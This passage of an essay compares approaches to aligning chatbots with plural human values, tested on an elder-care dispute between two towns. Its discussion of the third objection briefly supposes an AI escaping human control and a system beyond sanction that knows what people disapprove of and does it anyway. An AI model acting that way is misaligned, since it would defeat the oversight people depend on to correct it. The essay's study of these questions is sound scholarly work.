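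Community customisation would let Alder and Birch adjust how the chatbot talks about family duties, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation would let the system keep learning from approval and disapproval after release, so it could follow a town's changing customs. Polycentric governance would divide decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. One company could still supply the underlying model and its basic safety limits, while others adapted it for local use.

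A town is a crude unit for this purpose. The daughter may live in Alder but come from a family that moved there from Birch. Fathers and uncles in Alder may also do most of the talking about duty, even though daughters provide most of the care. A version that follows "the community" could repeat the view of whoever speaks for it. Dividing authority among several bodies gives dissenters more places to complain, but Leibo and colleagues don't explain how the system should choose between a community and a member who rejects its rules. They argue for the framework but report no trial of it.

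### Norms that keep changing

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, also thinks developers should start from social life, but she focuses on how groups decide what is acceptable. In her view, developers use RLHF to try to extract values from people's heads and Constitutional AI to try to extract them from a document. She thinks both methods treat values as fixed content that can be put into a model, whereas norms exist only as long as people keep following and enforcing them. Her example is mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the accepted behaviour kept changing.

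A written rule also needs someone to interpret it. A national constitution can use a phrase as vague as "due process" because courts decide what it means in new cases. Other rules determine what evidence the courts may hear, who may argue and how judges settle a disagreement. A chatbot's constitution might tell it to support healthy family relationships, but there is no court to decide whether that means encouraging the daughter to give way to her brother or helping her stand up to him.

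Hadfield therefore wants AI with "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what its members accept. Suppose a company rewards a robot for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot may knock the vase over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A person paid per box would fill the gap in her instructions by predicting how others would react. She would walk around the vase because she knows that her employer might dock her wages and that other people would think her foolish.

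Her laboratory is testing whether AI agents that pay special attention to what a group punishes are better at discovering its rules. The rules include silly, arbitrary ones, which she thinks are useful because they help maintain a group's system of norms. She described the experiments in her talk but gave no results. She also proposes that juries of ordinary people should judge the behaviour of AI systems, and that new digital institutions should tell AI agents how human institutions would classify an action.

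An audience member asked Hadfield whether each person already carries a model of society's norms that RLHF could extract. She agreed but said the extracted model would go out of date. How much this matters depends on how fast norms change. Customs about ageing parents may shift over decades, so a developer who collected new ratings or revised a constitution every few months could keep up. Her argument is stronger for an AI agent that works among many groups and keeps meeting situations that no rating or document covered.

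Predicting a norm is also different from endorsing it, as the dispute over Delphi showed. A normatively competent chatbot could tell the daughter that her relatives in Alder would probably shun her. That might be very useful to her, but it wouldn't show that she was doing anything wrong. Hadfield acknowledges this limit. She describes her task as predicting how people will classify behaviour, and leaves human institutions to decide what should be accepted.

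### Preferences as clues to values

A developer who knows that the daughter picked a reply recommending a care home still doesn't know why. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other, and then decide, so a preference records only the last step.

Sometimes a person weighs two options and can't rank them, yet doesn't consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. A single reward can't represent such a choice, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The daughter may face the same difficulty if one option is safer and the other lets her mother stay among her own things.

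Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence of values, but that AI shouldn't be trained to satisfy them. They want AI to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good general assistant would admit uncertainty about what the daughter values and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. It would also respect the interests of her mother and brother, who aren't in the conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters already apply such standards when they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, even if developers call the results preferences.

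Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when negotiation doesn't produce an agreement, AI could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. This brings back some of the idealisation that critics of convergence wanted to avoid, because someone has to predict what reasonable people would accept. But it requires much less than agreement on all values. For example, Alder and Birch might both accept that nobody should move the mother by deceiving her.

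For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. This finding partly reflects their sample, which they drew from research published between 2016 and 2024 that cited at least one of four influential papers, all closely connected with training on human preferences. It therefore describes that tradition better than the whole field.

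Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose "thick models of value" to replace bare preferences. Such a model should separate values from fads, addictions and outside pressure. It should also represent values that people share, and preserve enough of the reasons behind them to apply them in new situations. A written principle gives too little guidance for new situations. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving answers.

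They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but leaves its content open. One possible rule is to count something as a value only if a person attends to it when making a choice and cares about it for more than its usefulness. Another is to look for ways to improve a person's values. For example, if honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first. The brother and sister might find that they both want their mother to be among people who know her, and then look for a care home near her friends.

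The moral graph study by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman is the most developed example. Some participants first wanted a chatbot to tell a girl considering an abortion not to have one, because of what the Bible says. After being interviewed, they mentioned considerations like whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its outcome fair, even if their own value didn't win.

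That level of acceptance is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it may be partly because the interview changed the question. Someone who believes abortion is wrong can also want the girl to have wise mentors, and recording only the second view leaves out the one that caused the disagreement. A grammar of values isn't completely neutral either. Its designers must decide whether family honour is a value or a form of social pressure, and Leibo and colleagues would expect the answer to reflect the designers' own culture.

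Edelman and colleagues warn that treating morality mainly as a conflict over power may lead people to stop giving each other reasons. This is a fair warning to conflict theorists, because if the chatbot treats bargaining as the only option for the brother and sister, their shared worry about their mother's loneliness may never come up.

### Three objections to the appropriateness framework

When Leibo and colleagues shared their essay on an online forum, one reader objected that they had misunderstood coherent extrapolated volition. He argued that it allows people to have different values and tells an AI to act only where those values cohere. Leibo replied that somebody still has to measure where they cohere. The people who do this belong to a particular culture, and outsiders may think they have imposed their own values. Leibo accepted that this criticism applied to practical versions of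 the idea, not to the idea in the abstract.

The reader is right that the proposal doesn't assume people would agree on everything. Leibo is also right that anyone who carries it out could mistake local values for universal ones, but his own framework faces the same problem, since somebody must decide who belongs to Alder and what its norms are. A partial check would be to have teams from both towns look for shared values independently and compare their lists. If the lists barely overlapped, the measurement would depend mainly on who was doing it.

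Another reader said that some practices are atrocities whatever a community thinks of them, and that she couldn't reconcile this with the framework's emphasis on compromise. Leibo and colleagues deny in the essay that "anything goes". They support widely held condemnations of acts such as war crimes, but defend them as practical principles that protect coexistence, not as timeless truths. When someone asked Hadfield about communities with terrible values, she said that people must deal with such communities through human institutions, and that it would be undemocratic for researchers to choose good values and build them into AI.

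The objection succeeds against any version of the framework that judges norms only by whether they keep a society stable, because a society can be stable when its victims are too weak to resist. Leibo and colleagues mention that coercion can maintain stability, and give the example of the US government enforcing desegregation. Their theory can explain how that conflict was managed, but it gives no reason to say that the segregationists would still have been wrong if they had won. However, the objection doesn't prove that all ideal reasoners would agree, since a person can be certain that slavery is wrong without believing that they would.

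This is an argument for developers to set a minimum standard that no community can change. If the son in Alder planned to lock his mother in her room while he was at work, the chatbot should object, whatever his neighbours thought. The standard will reflect the values of whoever chooses it. Publishing it and letting outsiders challenge it would reduce that danger but not remove it.

A third reader expected AI to escape human control within years and thought teaching chatbots contextual manners missed the point. Leibo answered that rudeness is just the form of inappropriate behaviour people see most often today. He said the same kind of failure could do far more damage as people give AI more authority to act, and that lessons from chatbots would carry over. In the essay, he and his colleagues also propose preventing any person, company or AI system from gaining overwhelming power, and designing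 feedback that gets stronger when someone tries to manipulate it.

This answers the charge that the framework is only about politeness, but it doesn't solve the reader's problem. Norms depend on sanctions, and a system that nobody can sanction could learn what people disapprove of and do it anyway. Leibo and colleagues don't say how feedback would become stronger under attack. It is sensible to try to prevent such a system from arising, but the framework offers little help if that fails. The same objection applies to coherent extrapolated volition, because an AI could predict perfectly what people would want on reflection and still not act on it. Neither approach explains how to make a very powerful system act on the values it has learned, so this exchange gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

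### Testing the approaches on the care dispute

The approaches would lead developers to collect different data about the family's dispute, and each could be wrong in a different way.

| Approach | Data to collect | What to train | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealising | Judgements before and after people in both towns get the same facts, arguments and time to think, repeated a year later | A model that favours replies matching the judgements people keep | People's considered judgements last no longer than their first reactions |
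| Appropriateness framework | What people in each town praise and punish, and who settles family disputes | A shared model that each town can adjust | Local versions help families no more than a general one, or they harm people who reject local norms |
| Hadfield's normative competence | Reactions to unusual cases, and verdicts from local juries | A model that predicts how an unfamiliar town will judge a new case | The model fails in new towns, or a regularly updated document works as well |
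| Thick models of value | Interviews about what people attend to when they choose | A model that applies those values and can explain how | Different interviewers find different values in the same person |

If Alder and Birch still disagreed after a year of shared information and discussion, that would be some evidence against the claim that ideal reasoners would agree. But the claim is hard to refute, because a defender could always reply that a year wasn't long enough. Their disagreement wouldn't count against training on reflective judgements, as long as each person's considered view proved more stable and informative than her first one.

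A good reply might be much the same under all four approaches. The chatbot could ask what the mother wants, explain the medical risks, help the daughter find out what her brother means by abandonment, and mention how her relatives are likely to react. The approaches would differ if the daughter insisted on a verdict. A model trained to follow local norms would tend to side with the son in Alder and the daughter in Birch. One trained on considered judgements would do the same if the towns still disagreed, but it would give both the same answer if their disagreement had come from false beliefs about care homes. An assistant of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe might decline to rank the options.

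A trial could randomly assign families in both towns to these versions and interview the mother, the daughter and the son separately a year later. Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, because a chatbot that agreed with the daughter might please her while making her mother miserable. The researchers should also record whether the mother had a real say and whether she is safe. If mothers in both towns wanted the same thing, and their children had guessed wrong about it, then asking the mothers would improve the chatbot more than adapting it to either town.
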